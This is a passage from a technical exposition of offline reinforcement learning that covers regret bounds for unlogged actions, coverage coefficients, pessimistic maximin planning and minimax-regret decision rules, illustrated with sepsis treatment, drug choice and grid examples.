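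The log has the same distribution in all k environments, so a learning algorithm's choice also has the same distribution. Let pᵢ be the probability that the resulting policy takes unseen action i, averaged over logs and over any random numbers the algorithm uses. These k probabilities sum to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/k. In the environment where that action is the good one, the expected return is pᵢ · V_max, which is at most V_max/k. The *regret*, the best achievable return minus the return of the chosen policy, is therefore at least

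(1 − 1/k) · V_max.

This bound does not depend on the number of records. With V_max = 20, the worst regret is at least 10 for two unseen actions and 16 for five. In the sepsis problem, if the doctors used only one of the 30 treatment combinations in some state, and it was worth 0, the other 29 would be unseen and the bound would be 19.3. With only one unseen action (k = 1), the bound is zero, because a learner whose known action is worth 0 can take the only alternative without risk.

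The loss can be this large only if the known action is poor. If that action gives a reward of c per step, always taking it limits the regret to at most (1−c) · V_max, which is half of V_max when c = 0.5. The discussion of minimax regret covers which rule makes the largest regret as small as possible.

The proof also relies on the policy not learning while it runs. A policy that could react to its rewards would try each action in turn and keep choosing the one that gave a reward of 1, losing at most k − 1 steps of reward. The bound also holds for policies that learn if the first choice leads permanently either to a state where every reward is 1 or to one where every reward is 0, because later choices then have no effect.

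*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses the same step, comparing models that differ only in the final rewards of actions missing from the dataset. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that even strong assumptions about a list of candidate value functions do not make learning efficient without an assumption about coverage.

### What "arbitrarily bad" means

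With rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed γ, the value of an unseen action may lie anywhere from 0 to V_max, so a policy can lose at most V_max. Authors often write that an unseen action can be arbitrarily bad, which in this setting can only mean that its value may lie anywhere in that range.

That maximum grows with the horizon, from 20 for γ = 0.95 to 1,000 for γ = 0.999. One unseen action can lower the return this much because we do not know where it leads. If we knew it led to the same next state as a covered action, and only its reward was unknown, taking it once would change the return by at most 1.

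*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) evaluates policies by their average reward per step over an effectively unlimited horizon. If the log has too little data from the states a good policy passes through before it settles, no algorithm can guarantee a policy less than 1/2 below the best average reward, however much data the log has from the states where the good policy settles. A gap in the data that affects only the first few steps can therefore lower the reward permanently.

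If rewards have no known bounds, every policy's worst-case regret is infinite, so it can't be used to compare policies. In the one-state example, a policy that avoids the unseen action has enormous regret if that action's reward is a million per step, and a policy that takes it one time in a hundred has enormous regret if the reward is minus a million.

Limiting average rewards is enough, and Li and colleagues allow individual rewards to be unbounded. But the limit has to come from outside the log. Even if every logged reward lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an unseen state-action pair could still have a reward of 0 or 1. In the sepsis problem, researchers set the limits themselves when they chose the scores for discharge and death. If the reward were the cost of treatment, someone would have to know the largest possible bill.

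### The cost of covering every policy

One response is to collect data on every action in every state, so that M(K) contains only the true MDP. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show how much data this can require. They consider it trivial that a learner can fail when the log omits important actions, so they let the learner choose the most favorable data distribution.

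The environment is a tree. Each state has A actions, and each action leads to a new state that no other action reaches. The depth H is 1/(1−γ), rounded down. Only the final states, or leaves, give a reward. The reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every leaf except one, where it is 1 with probability ½ + ε. The learner knows the whole tree except for the position of this leaf.

The tree has Aᴴ leaves, so no matter how the learner divides the data among them, some leaf gets at most 1/Aᴴ of it. The policy that always goes to that leaf therefore has a coverage coefficient at least of order Aᴴ. Finding the better leaf takes on the order of Aᴴ · ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, even for a learner who can explore. With two actions and γ = 0.95, H is 20 and the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. With 30 actions and 13 decisions, it would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁹.

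The tree has no unseen pairs if the logging policy chooses every action with positive probability. But a million episodes can reach at most a million leaves, so almost every leaf in the larger tree has no records. For a log of realistic size, this is as bad as a logging policy that never reaches those leaves.

The difficulty comes from having to cover every policy in an environment where different histories lead to different states. When different histories can lead to the same state, far less data can be enough. Chen and Jiang give the example of an agent that sees camera images of a small maze. The number of possible images may be unlimited, but each depends only on the agent's position. They prove that some distribution of data then has a coverage coefficient no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions. For 200 positions and 30 actions, this bound is 6,000.

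A method that ignores states treats every environment as if it were a tree. Importance sampling, for example, weights each logged episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. Jiang and Xie point out that if this ratio can be as large as C at one step, it can reach Cᴴ over H steps. In their example with one state and two actions logged equally often, a 20-step episode containing only the first action gets a weight of 2²⁰ when evaluating a policy that always takes that action.

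### States that never recur

Blood pressure, temperature and most other medical measurements vary continuously. If a state consists of such measurements at full precision, no two patients are ever in exactly the same state. Each state then has probability zero, so defining K as the pairs with positive probability leaves it almost empty.

The logging policy itself soon leaves such a set. Suppose all episodes start in the same state but the next state is continuous. After one step, every policy is in a state with no covered pairs, so τ is at most 1. With γ = 0.95, the range of possible returns has a width of at least 0.95 × 20 = 19 out of 20. This holds even for the logging policy, although averaging the returns from 1,000 complete logged episodes would give its value to within 0.86 with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality.

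The contradiction comes from defining M(K) one pair at a time. In a finite MDP, this definition gives exactly the environments observationally equivalent to the true one. In a continuous MDP, it also includes environments that would have produced very different logs. Environments with the same distribution of logs must give the logging policy the same return, so the pair-by-pair definition discards information in the log.

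Requiring the same distribution of logs would fix this for an infinite log, but a finite log would still leave gaps between the logged states, as in Fonteneau and colleagues' deterministic case. Jiang and Xie note that a suitable logging policy can visit every state-action pair infinitely often if states and actions are finite, but not if they are continuous. But when the log is limited, a very large finite space is no easier to cover than a continuous one. Twenty measurements with ten levels each give 10²⁰ states, and hardly any of them would appear twice in the log.

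Liu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by sorting patients into 200 groups, so that a record of one patient counts as evidence about others in the group with somewhat different measurements. Kidambi and colleagues count a pair as known if they can guarantee that their model is accurate there, whether or not the pair is in the log. Both approaches need an assumption about how similar unlogged states are to logged ones, so the range of returns depends on that assumption as well as on the data.

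## What does planning for the worst return choose?

The lower end of a policy's range of returns is what the policy is sure to earn, whatever the unseen pairs do. Maximin planning, the form that pessimism takes here, chooses the policy with the highest lower end. Write J_M(π) for the return of policy π in environment M, and L(π) for the lowest value of J_M(π) over all M in M(K). The planner then solves

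max over π of L(π) = max over π of min over M in M(K) of J_M(π).

In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, a policy that takes the unseen action with probability x at each step returns 5(1 − x) + 10ux. The worst case is u = 0, which leaves 5(1 − x). Maximin planning therefore sets x = 0 and guarantees a return of 5.

### One environment is worst for every policy

M(K) contains infinitely many environments, and each policy could have a different worst one. The problem is much simpler if unseen pairs can lead to an absorbing state where every reward is 0. Let M₀ be the environment where every unseen pair gives a reward of 0 and leads to that state. M₀ agrees with the true MDP on the covered pairs, so it belongs to M(K).

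In M₀, a policy earns B, its expected discounted reward before its exit time, and nothing afterwards. No compatible environment gives it a lower return, so L(π) equals the return of π in M₀ for every π. Maximin planning over M(K) is therefore ordinary planning in M₀. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, so the planner can choose a policy without randomness or memory. Kidambi and colleagues plan in an environment of this kind, and starting a Q-learning table at zero has the same effect.

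If the logging policy runs indefinitely, every state it reaches has at least one covered action. In M₀ that action is worth at least 0, while an unseen action is worth exactly 0, so the planner never gains by choosing an unseen action. Maximin planning therefore finds the best policy that uses only logged actions. This policy returns at least as much as the logging policy, and sometimes far more. For example, a log of random moves in a maze may rarely reach the exit but still cover every move on the shortest route.

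M₀ can be harsher than anyone intends. On the 0-to-1 scale for the sepsis problem, death gives a reward of 0 once, and every empty step afterwards gives 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a patient who dies at once has a return of 49.5, but a patient who enters the zero-reward state has a return of 0. In M₀, giving an untried drug is therefore as bad as the patient dying again every four hours. The researchers chose the scores, so they know that a death counts only once. If they keep only the environments that use their scores, immediate death replaces the zero-reward state and, by the same argument, is the worst outcome for every policy.

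### The robust Bellman recursion

Without an absorbing state of this kind, different policies can have different worst environments, since an unseen pair does most harm by leading to whichever state a policy handles worst. The planner can still work state by state. Let U(s, a) be the set of rewards r and next-state distributions p that nature, the imagined opponent, may choose at the pair (s, a). The value V(s) of a state under maximin planning then satisfies

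V(s) = max over a of min over (r, p) in U(s, a) of [ r + γ · Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the robust version of the Bellman equation, which defines the values of an ordinary MDP and has no minimum. To solve it, the planner starts from any table of values and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) restates the standard result that this converges to the unique solution. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 an error of 10 falls below 0.01 in 66 rounds.

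At a covered pair in M(K), the reward and transition are fixed. At an unseen pair, the worst case is a reward of 0 and a move to the state with the lowest V. A covered action gives a reward of at least 0 and leads to states with at least that lowest V, so again an unseen action is never better than a covered one. In the one-state example, taking the unseen action once and the known action from then on is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in the worst case, compared with 5 for always taking the known action.

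A finite log leaves some uncertainty about the transition probabilities at every state-action pair. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 2 with observed frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 7.2. If the confidence set has a radius of 0.1 in total-variation distance, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst, and the average falls to 6.4. Suppose a second action leads to the same states with an average of 6.8, but is recorded often enough to have a radius of 0.01. Its worst-case average is 6.72, so the planner would choose it over the first. At a radius of 1, the worst case puts all the probability on the state worth 2.

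### Why nature has to choose separately for each pair

The recursion takes a separate minimum at each pair, which is valid only if nature's choice at one pair does not limit its choices at other pairs. This condition is called *(s, a)-rectangularity* because the set of environments is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits it to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). It credits Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) with a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, where nature chooses separately for each state but may link the actions within a state. M(K) is (s, a)-rectangular because it includes every combination of choices at unseen pairs. A confidence set made of one ball per pair is also (s, a)-rectangular, but a set with a single likelihood threshold for the whole log is not.

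An example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows what is lost when a planner ignores links between pairs. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The planner knows that exactly one action is good, but not which. With γ = 0.9, the guarantees are:

| What the planner assumes or does | Guaranteed return |
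|---|---|
| Lets nature choose separately for each action | 0 |
| Uses the link, choosing at random every time | 2.37 |
| Uses the link, choosing at random once and then repeating or switching | 4.29 |

In the first row, nature makes both actions bad, although the planner knows this is impossible. The last row needs a policy with memory, which the recursion above does not cover.

Dropping rectangularity also makes the computation harder. For a fixed policy and a rectangular set, nature's problem is an MDP whose "actions" are the transition probabilities it may choose. For a general set, the lecture notes prove that even finding one fixed policy's worst return can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Their proof uses an environment where nature tries to keep the process away from the only rewarding state. The longest delay nature can achieve depends on whether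 a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which is NP-hard to decide.

### The guarantee against any comparison policy

Let π̂ be the maximin policy, J(π) the return of π in the true MDP, and π any policy we would like to compare it with. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, by Uehara and Sun, uses an argument that takes three lines:

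1. L(π̂) ≤ J(π̂), because the true MDP is in the set.
2. L(π) ≤ L(π̂), because π̂ has the highest worst-case return.
3. Therefore J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, worst-case planning guarantees that the chosen policy's shortfall against π is at most the amount by which the worst case underestimates π's return. This bound holds however low the estimates for other policies are, provided that none is too high.

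For M(K), the underestimate is what π actually earns after it leaves the data, which is at most E[γ^τ]/(1−γ). The earlier policy has a 10% chance of leaving the data at step 3, so with γ = 0.95, the maximin policy's return is at most 1.71 lower than that policy's. The maximin policy does at least as well as any policy that never leaves the data.

### How much data the guarantee needs

With a finite log, the underestimate also includes sampling error, which depends on how well the data cover π. Let

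d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σ γᵗ · (probability that π is in s and takes a at step t),

summed over all t from 0. This is the share of its discounted time that π spends on the pair. Let μ(s, a) be the pair's share of the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the coverage coefficient C_π as the smallest number for which d^π(s, a) ≤ C_π · μ(s, a) at every pair. If an action makes up a twentieth of a one-state log, the policy that always takes it has C_π = 20.

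Uehara and Sun assume that the rewards are known and that the true transitions appear somewhere in a list of m candidate models. They keep the candidates that stay close to the best-fitting model on the logged steps, as described earlier, and choose the maximin policy over them. From n independent records, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c · (1−γ)⁻² · √( C_π · ln(c′m/δ) / n )

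for every comparison policy π simultaneously, including those with memory. Here c and c′ are constants that do not depend on the problem. In place of C_π, the theorem itself has a coefficient that is never larger and can be much smaller. It compares the candidate models' errors where π goes with their errors in the data, so uncovered pairs do no harm if all the candidates predict them correctly.

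When the candidates are all possible transitions among S states with A actions, a term of order S²A, up to a logarithmic factor, replaces the logarithm. For 200 patient groups and 30 treatments, S²A is 1.2 million. Results designed for finite MDPs are less demanding. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty from estimated values instead of minimizing over a set, as do Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The last column below gives the number of records for a problem the size of the sepsis one, with γ = 0.99, C_π = 2 and a permitted shortfall ε of 10 out of 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

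| Analysis | Records needed | Sepsis-sized problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uehara and Sun | C_π S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 2.4 trillion |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | C_π S / ((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 40 billion |
| Li, Shi and colleagues | C_π S / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 4 million |

The real log has 335,703 steps, and even the best of these guarantees requires about 12 times as many, although the log may well be enough in practice for a problem easier than the worst case. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that restates the last of these results, points out that the number of records can be far below S²A, which is too few to estimate the transition probabilities reliably. A planner can still find a good policy with a poor model of most of the environment, because the model only needs to be accurate in the states a good policy visits.

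### A grid with an unlogged door

In this example, a grid has two rows and four columns, with a wall between the rows that is open only at the right-hand end. The start is at the top left. The goal, directly below it, gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and every other reward is 0. The logged route goes three cells right, one down and three left. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78. The wall also has a door between the start and the goal. The log covers every move except the one through the door.

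If the door opens onto the goal, using it returns 9. If the door can lead to an absorbing zero-reward state, its worst-case return is 0, and maximin planning takes the long way round. This plan is guaranteed to return at least as much as any logged route, but it could return 4.22 less than using the door.

Now suppose we know that the eight cells are the only states. The worst the door can do is leave us at the start, the cell furthest from the goal. A policy that tries it once and then takes the long way guarantees 0.9 × 4.78 = 4.30. It risks 0.48 for a possible gain of 4.22. Maximin planning still refuses, because it compares only the guarantees of 4.78 and 4.30 and ignores what happens if the door opens. (A planner that minimizes regret would take that possible gain into account.)

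### When the guarantee promises little

The guarantee is of little use unless the comparison policy is good. In the one-state example, if the known action gives 0.1 per step, maximin planning still chooses it and gets a return of 1, even if the unseen action gives 0.9 per step and would have returned 9. The theorem still holds, but the only policy with a finite C_π is the poor one. This may be a mild concern for hospital logs, which usually contain competent decisions, but it is serious for a log of a failing treatment protocol that nobody varied.

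A finite log can also have too few records for any policy to stay within it. Suppose that at every step, whatever the policy does, there is a 10% chance of entering a state with no records. Planning in M₀ then weights a reward t steps ahead by (0.9γ)ᵗ instead of γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, no policy has a guaranteed return above 9.2 out of 100, and a reward ten steps ahead is weighted by 0.32 instead of 0.90. The planner may therefore choose a treatment that helps a little today over one that cures the patient next week. If every policy leaves the data at its first action, every guaranteed return is 0 and maximin planning cannot choose between them.

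The coefficient C_π can also make a policy look worse than it is. A policy that takes an unseen action once in a million steps has an infinite C_π, but its exit time is usually so late that the unseen action adds almost nothing to the range of returns. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that one can require a bounded coverage ratio on only some state-action pairs and add a term for the time the policy spends on the others.

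### Is pessimism the best possible rule?

Researchers call a rule *minimax optimal* over a class of problems if its largest regret on that class is within a constant factor of the smallest that any rule can achieve, usually ignoring logarithmic factors. The class determines whether pessimism is minimax optimal and whether other rules are too.

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study *bandits*, which have one state and a single decision. They score each action by its observed average reward plus α/√n, where n is the action's number of records, and choose the highest score. With a suitable negative α, the score is the lower end of the action's confidence interval, so choosing the highest score is maximin planning. With α = 0, the rule chooses the action with the highest average, and a positive α favors actions with few records.

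All these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the adjustment is no wider than the confidence interval. If the rarest action has n_min records, no rule can guarantee a regret below the order of 1/√n_min, and each of these comes close to that. An action with four records may be much better or much worse than it looks, so a rule risks missing the best action if it avoids it and choosing a bad one if it takes it. The proof assumes at least one record of every action, but the one-state example has the same symmetry, since always taking the known action and always taking the unseen one can each lose 5.

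The rules still perform differently in particular environments. If the log has many records of a good action and few of the bad ones, pessimism does well and optimism picks a bad action. The results reverse if the log has many records of all the bad actions and few of the good ones. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 actions. They also proved that no rule can stay within a constant factor of the best minimax-optimal rule in every environment.

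They also find reasons to favor pessimism. Suppose that m of k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each. Their regret bound for pessimism is then lower than the one for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k−m)!/k!, which is 99.6% for five actions out of ten. This is because pessimism needs only one good action among the well-recorded ones, while optimism needs all the bad actions to be among them. The result compares upper bounds, but in simulations pessimism also won in a growing share of cases as k increased. Both findings assume that the well-recorded actions are chosen at random, and a hospital does not choose its treatments that way. Pessimism also does better if each environment's regret is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. However, this gives less weight to regret in environments where the log contains little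 information about the best action, which is where pessimism does badly.

Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where the best policy's coverage coefficient, C*, is below a given limit. In a bandit, the best action then makes up at least 1/C* of the data. Choosing the action with the highest average reward fails badly in their example, where the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears only once in the log, with a reward of 1, it looks best. Even when the best action makes up about 90% of the log, the regret need not shrink as the log grows, because the number of other actions can grow too. The regret of pessimism is of order √(C*/N) for N records, ignoring logarithms, and no rule does better for C* ≥ 2.

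When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data, so a planner who knows this can pick the most common action. The chance of error then falls exponentially with N. Pessimism improves more slowly, and no single penalty setting is optimal for C* both below and above 2. But in one-step problems with two or more states, pessimism is optimal for every C*.

For MDPs, the method of Rashidinejad and colleagues needed (1−γ)⁻² times as much data as they could prove necessary, a factor of 10,000 when γ = 0.99. Li, Shi and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, by using a sharper penalty and proving a matching lower bound. Their result holds for every permitted shortfall from 0 to V_max. An earlier method reached the same rate only after about C*S/(1−γ)⁵ records, or 4 trillion in the sepsis-sized problem.

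These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, who fix the number of records and allow any action to be the best, including the one rarest in the log. A limit on C* excludes the environments where pessimism does worst, which are those where the log barely covers the best policy. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether the limit holds. In the one-state example, C* is 1 if u is below 0.5 and infinite if u is above it, and the log is the same in both cases.

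## What changes when the planner minimises worst-case regret?

A maximin planner ignores how much more another policy might have earned. Minimax regret takes that loss into account. Let J*_M be the best return that any policy can get in environment M. The planner then solves

min over π of max over M in M(K) of [ J*_M − J_M(π) ].

In a single environment M, the optimal return J*_M is a constant, so the policy with the highest return also has the lowest regret. Jiang and Xie point out that maximising return and minimising regret differ only when a pessimistic planner judges each policy by its worst case across several environments.

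The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in the early 1950s as an alternative to Abraham Wald's, which judges a decision by its worst expected loss. Under Savage's rule, an environment where every choice does badly has little influence on the decision, because no other choice would have done much better.

### One unseen action

Let the known action give r per step and the unseen action u, and let the policy take the unseen action with probability x. If u is above r, the regret per step is (1 − x)(u − r), which is largest at u = 1. If u is below r, the regret is x(r − u), which is largest at u = 0. The two worst cases are therefore

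(1 − x)(1 − r) and x · r.

Raising x lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1 − r. The largest regret is then r(1 − r) per step, or r(1 − r) · V_max in total.

For r = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this gives:

| Policy | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the known action | 5 | 5 |
| Always the unseen action | 0 | 5 |
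| Each with probability one half | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mixed policy halves both the guaranteed return and the largest regret. For r = 0.1, the planner would take the unseen action 90% of the time.

The 2.5 is an average over the coin tosses. If the planner tosses a coin once and sticks to the result, the loss after the toss can still be 5. If a hospital gave each treatment to half its patients, though, the average over patients would be close to the calculated one. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, Manski considers a similar choice between a standard treatment with known properties and a new one with unknown properties. A new group of patients arrives each period, so the planner can learn from earlier groups, which is not possible with the fixed policies here.

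### Missing outcomes

The same calculation works when both options are uncertain. Suppose a hospital has outcomes for 80% of the patients who took drug A, and 70% of those patients recovered. With no assumption about the missing outcomes, A's recovery rate is between 0.56 and 0.76. For drug B, it has outcomes for only half the patients, 80% of whom recovered, so B's rate is between 0.40 and 0.90.

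If a share x of future patients gets B, the largest regret is 0.34(1 − x) when B is better and 0.36x when A is better. Setting these equal gives x = 0.34/0.70, or about 49%, and a largest regret of 0.17. Maximin gives everyone drug A because A's worst-case value is 0.56 and B's is 0.40, for a largest regret of 0.34.

These recovery rates also have sampling error. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) extends Manski's analysis to finite samples without large-sample approximations. The best rule chooses at random between two simpler rules. If any outcomes are missing, additional observations have no value beyond some finite sample size.

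Economists often prefer regret to maximin here because maximin can make the data worthless. Suppose that, before seeing the log, the planner chooses a rule that specifies what to do for every possible log. If both drugs might cure nobody, every rule has a worst-case recovery rate of 0, including rules that ignore the log. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that ignoring all data is maximin optimal in a large class of problems with normally distributed estimates. The maximin planner described earlier avoids this because it first uses the log to narrow the set of environments. Minimising worst-case regret also avoids it, because every rule has a regret of 0 in an environment where both drugs fail.

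Montiel Olea and colleagues show, however, that when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret, and all of them sometimes randomise. They identify the one that randomises least often, which may suit a hospital that would rather not assign treatments at random.

### Several unseen actions

Now let there be k unseen actions, and let y be the total probability of taking one of them. They all look the same to the planner, so it loses nothing by dividing y equally among them. The regret is largest in one of two kinds of environment. If every unseen action is worth 0, the regret per step is r · y. If one is worth 1 and the others 0, it is

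1 − y/k − (1 − y)r = (1 − r) + (r − 1/k) · y.

When r is above 1/k, both expressions increase with y, so the planner stays with the known action and has a largest regret of 1 − r. When r is below 1/k and there are at least two unseen actions, the second expression is always the larger and falls as y rises. The planner then abandons the known action and chooses among the unseen ones at random, with a largest regret of 1 − 1/k. (This equals the earlier lower bound for a worthless known action.)

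The table shows the probability of taking an unseen action, with the largest regret per step in brackets.

| Known reward r | 1 unseen action | 2 unseen actions | 3 unseen actions | 5 unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% (0.09) | 100% (0.50) | 100% (0.67) | 100% (0.80) |
| 0.3 | 70% (0.21) | 100% (0.50) | 100% (0.67) | 0% (0.70) |
| 0.5 | 50% (0.25) | Any (0.50) | 0% (0.50) | 0% (0.50) |
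| 0.8 | 20% (0.16) | 0% (0.20) | 0% (0.20) | 0% (0.20) |

Stoye (2006), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, also found that the result changes when there are more than two treatments. The minimax-regret rule divides patients between two undominated treatments, but with three or more it may give everyone the same one.

With many unseen actions, minimax regret is usually as cautious as maximin. If doctors have used only one of the 30 sepsis treatments in some state, the planner chooses that treatment whenever it is worth more than 1/29, or about 0.034, on the 0-to-1 scale. The policy also changes abruptly at the threshold. With five unseen actions, raising r from 0.19 to 0.21 switches the planner from never taking the known action to always taking it.

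### Do irrelevant alternatives matter?

Suppose a hospital has a standard treatment worth 0.5 and one untried drug. Under minimax regret, the hospital gives the drug to half its patients. If two more untried drugs then become available, it gives all its patients the standard treatment. The decision about the first drug changes even though nobody has learned anything about that drug and no patient receives the new ones.

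This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding options the planner doesn't choose should not change its choice among the others. Maximin satisfies the condition because a policy's lowest return doesn't depend on what else is available. The violation gives whoever writes the list of actions some influence over the planner's choice. Listing one untried drug as three separate doses would change that choice from trying the drug on half the patients to not trying it.

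A defender of regret can reply that the new drugs are relevant because they change how much the hospital might be missing. If it still gives the first drug to half the patients and the second drug would have cured everyone, the regret can be 0.75, compared with 0.5 for staying with the standard treatment. The defender can also reply that the problem with doses arises because M(K) lets the three doses have unrelated effects. If the hospital knows that they have the same effect, it can drop every environment where they differ, and the rule again gives the drug to half the patients.

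The second reply seems right to me about relabeling, but it does not help when the three drugs really are different. In that case, anyone who uses minimax regret has to accept that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

### The door in the grid

In the grid example, the long way round returns 4.78, and the door returns 9 if it opens onto the goal. Suppose the door always leads to the same place. The planner can take the long way immediately, or try the door first and take the long way if the planner is still at the start.

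If the door may lead to a zero-reward state with no way out, trying it risks losing 4.78 for a possible gain of 4.22. The planner that minimises worst-case regret tries it with probability 4.22/(4.22 + 4.78), or 47%, and its worst-case regret is 2.24. If the eight cells are the only states, trying the door risks losing only 0.48, so the planner tries it with probability 90% and its worst-case regret falls to 0.43.

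### Why planning state by state fails

The robust Bellman recursion finds the worst case separately at each state-action pair. This works for returns because lowering the value of one pair never raises the policy's return, whatever happens at the other pairs. Regret also depends on the best policy's return, and a change that lowers the chosen policy's return may lower the best policy's too.

For example, suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions worth v and w. Its regret is half the difference between them. If w is 0.6, the regret is largest at v = 0, where it is 0.3. If w is 0.4, the regret is largest at v = 1. The worst value of the first action therefore depends on the value of the second, even if the set of environments is rectangular and allows every combination of the two values. If the planner considers worst-case return instead, the worst v is always 0.

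This dependence makes the computation hard. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) cite Xu and Mannor's result that even finding the largest regret of one fixed policy is NP-complete for general robust MDPs. With a short list of possible environments, that step is easy, because one can solve each environment, compute the policy's regret in each one and take the largest, but finding the policy that minimises worst-case regret is still hard.

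*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves this using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₄ is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. The proof turns each variable into a state with two actions, true and false, and each clause into an environment. The process visits the variables in order and gives a reward of 1 once an action satisfies the clause. The rewards need scaling if later ones are discounted. Every environment is easy to solve alone, but a single policy has zero regret in all of them only if its actions satisfy every clause. The proof relies on a particular list of environments, so it does not show that the problem is equally hard for M(K).

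### Algorithms for a list of environments

Most of the methods that Lutz and colleagues compare start from a finite list of MDPs. Ahmed and co-workers wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can in principle solve exactly. They also proposed a faster approximation that adds up regrets step by step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes adapted value iteration to regret, with approximations that account for links between nature's choices over several steps. A simpler approach averages the MDPs and uses the best policy for the average.

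Lutz and colleagues' own algorithm, KAPS, searches the deterministic, memoryless policies. A problem with 16 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁶, or 4.3 billion, such policies. KAPS splits them into groups by requiring or forbidding an action in some state. For each environment, it calculates the best return possible within a group and subtracts it from the best return without restrictions. The largest of these differences is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every policy in the group. If this bound is no lower than the worst-case regret of the best policy found so far, KAPS discards the group. Given enough time, it is certain to find the best deterministic, memoryless policy.

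With a five-minute limit, KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 test problems, and the linear program did better by 0.01 on the other two. KAPS proved that its answer was the best possible on nine problems, compared with three for the linear program. In a taxi problem with 501 states, KAPS reached a regret of 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the best of the other methods, but several methods matched KAPS in the three maintenance problems.

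The paper mainly studies a planner that prepares several policies and learns which environment is the true one just before using them. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most on every type of problem. In the smallest version of Frozen Lake, where the holes may be in different places, every policy on its own had a worst-case regret of at least 1.00, but two policies together reduced it to zero. A planner with only a log cannot use this result directly, because it cannot determine from the log which member of M(K) is the true environment. A hospital that could run a short test before choosing a treatment plan would be closer to the paper's setting.

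For planning from a log, the restriction to deterministic policies is more serious. In the one-state example with r = 0.5, it raises the smallest possible worst-case regret from 2.5 to 5. The KAPS paper treats the restriction as mild on its test problems, where small sets of deterministic policies already had little or no regret. Listing the environments is another obstacle. Even if each unseen pair could only be good or bad, 20 unseen pairs would give over a million combinations, and KAPS's largest test had 100 environments.

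### Regret against a baseline

A hospital may care less about missing the best possible policy than about doing worse than it does now. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare each policy with a fixed baseline policy π_B and solve

max over π of min over M of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_B) ].

Copying the baseline gives a difference of 0 in every environment, so the best worst-case difference is at least 0. If the set contains the true MDP, the chosen policy's return in that MDP is therefore at least as high as the baseline's.

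On M(K), this rule chooses the same policies as maximin if the baseline is the logging policy. The logging policy takes only covered pairs, so its return is the same in every compatible environment, and subtracting a constant does not change which policy has the highest worst case. Petrik and colleagues prove a version of this for any baseline whose transitions are known exactly, and show that the problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

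The planner chooses differently when the baseline uses unseen actions. Suppose a new clinical guideline takes the unseen action with probability b in the one-state example. A policy that takes it with probability x gets (x − b)(u − r) more reward per step than the guideline. Unless x equals b, some value of u makes this difference negative, so the planner copies the guideline, even if the guideline always recommends the untried drug. This guarantees only that patients do no worse than under the guideline.

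The two rules can also disagree because of sampling error. Suppose the log contains so little data that the baseline's return could be anywhere between 2 and 8, while another policy is certain to return 3. Maximin chooses the other policy because its worst-case return is higher, even though it could return 5 less than the baseline. Minimizing baseline regret keeps the baseline, which has zero regret relative to itself.

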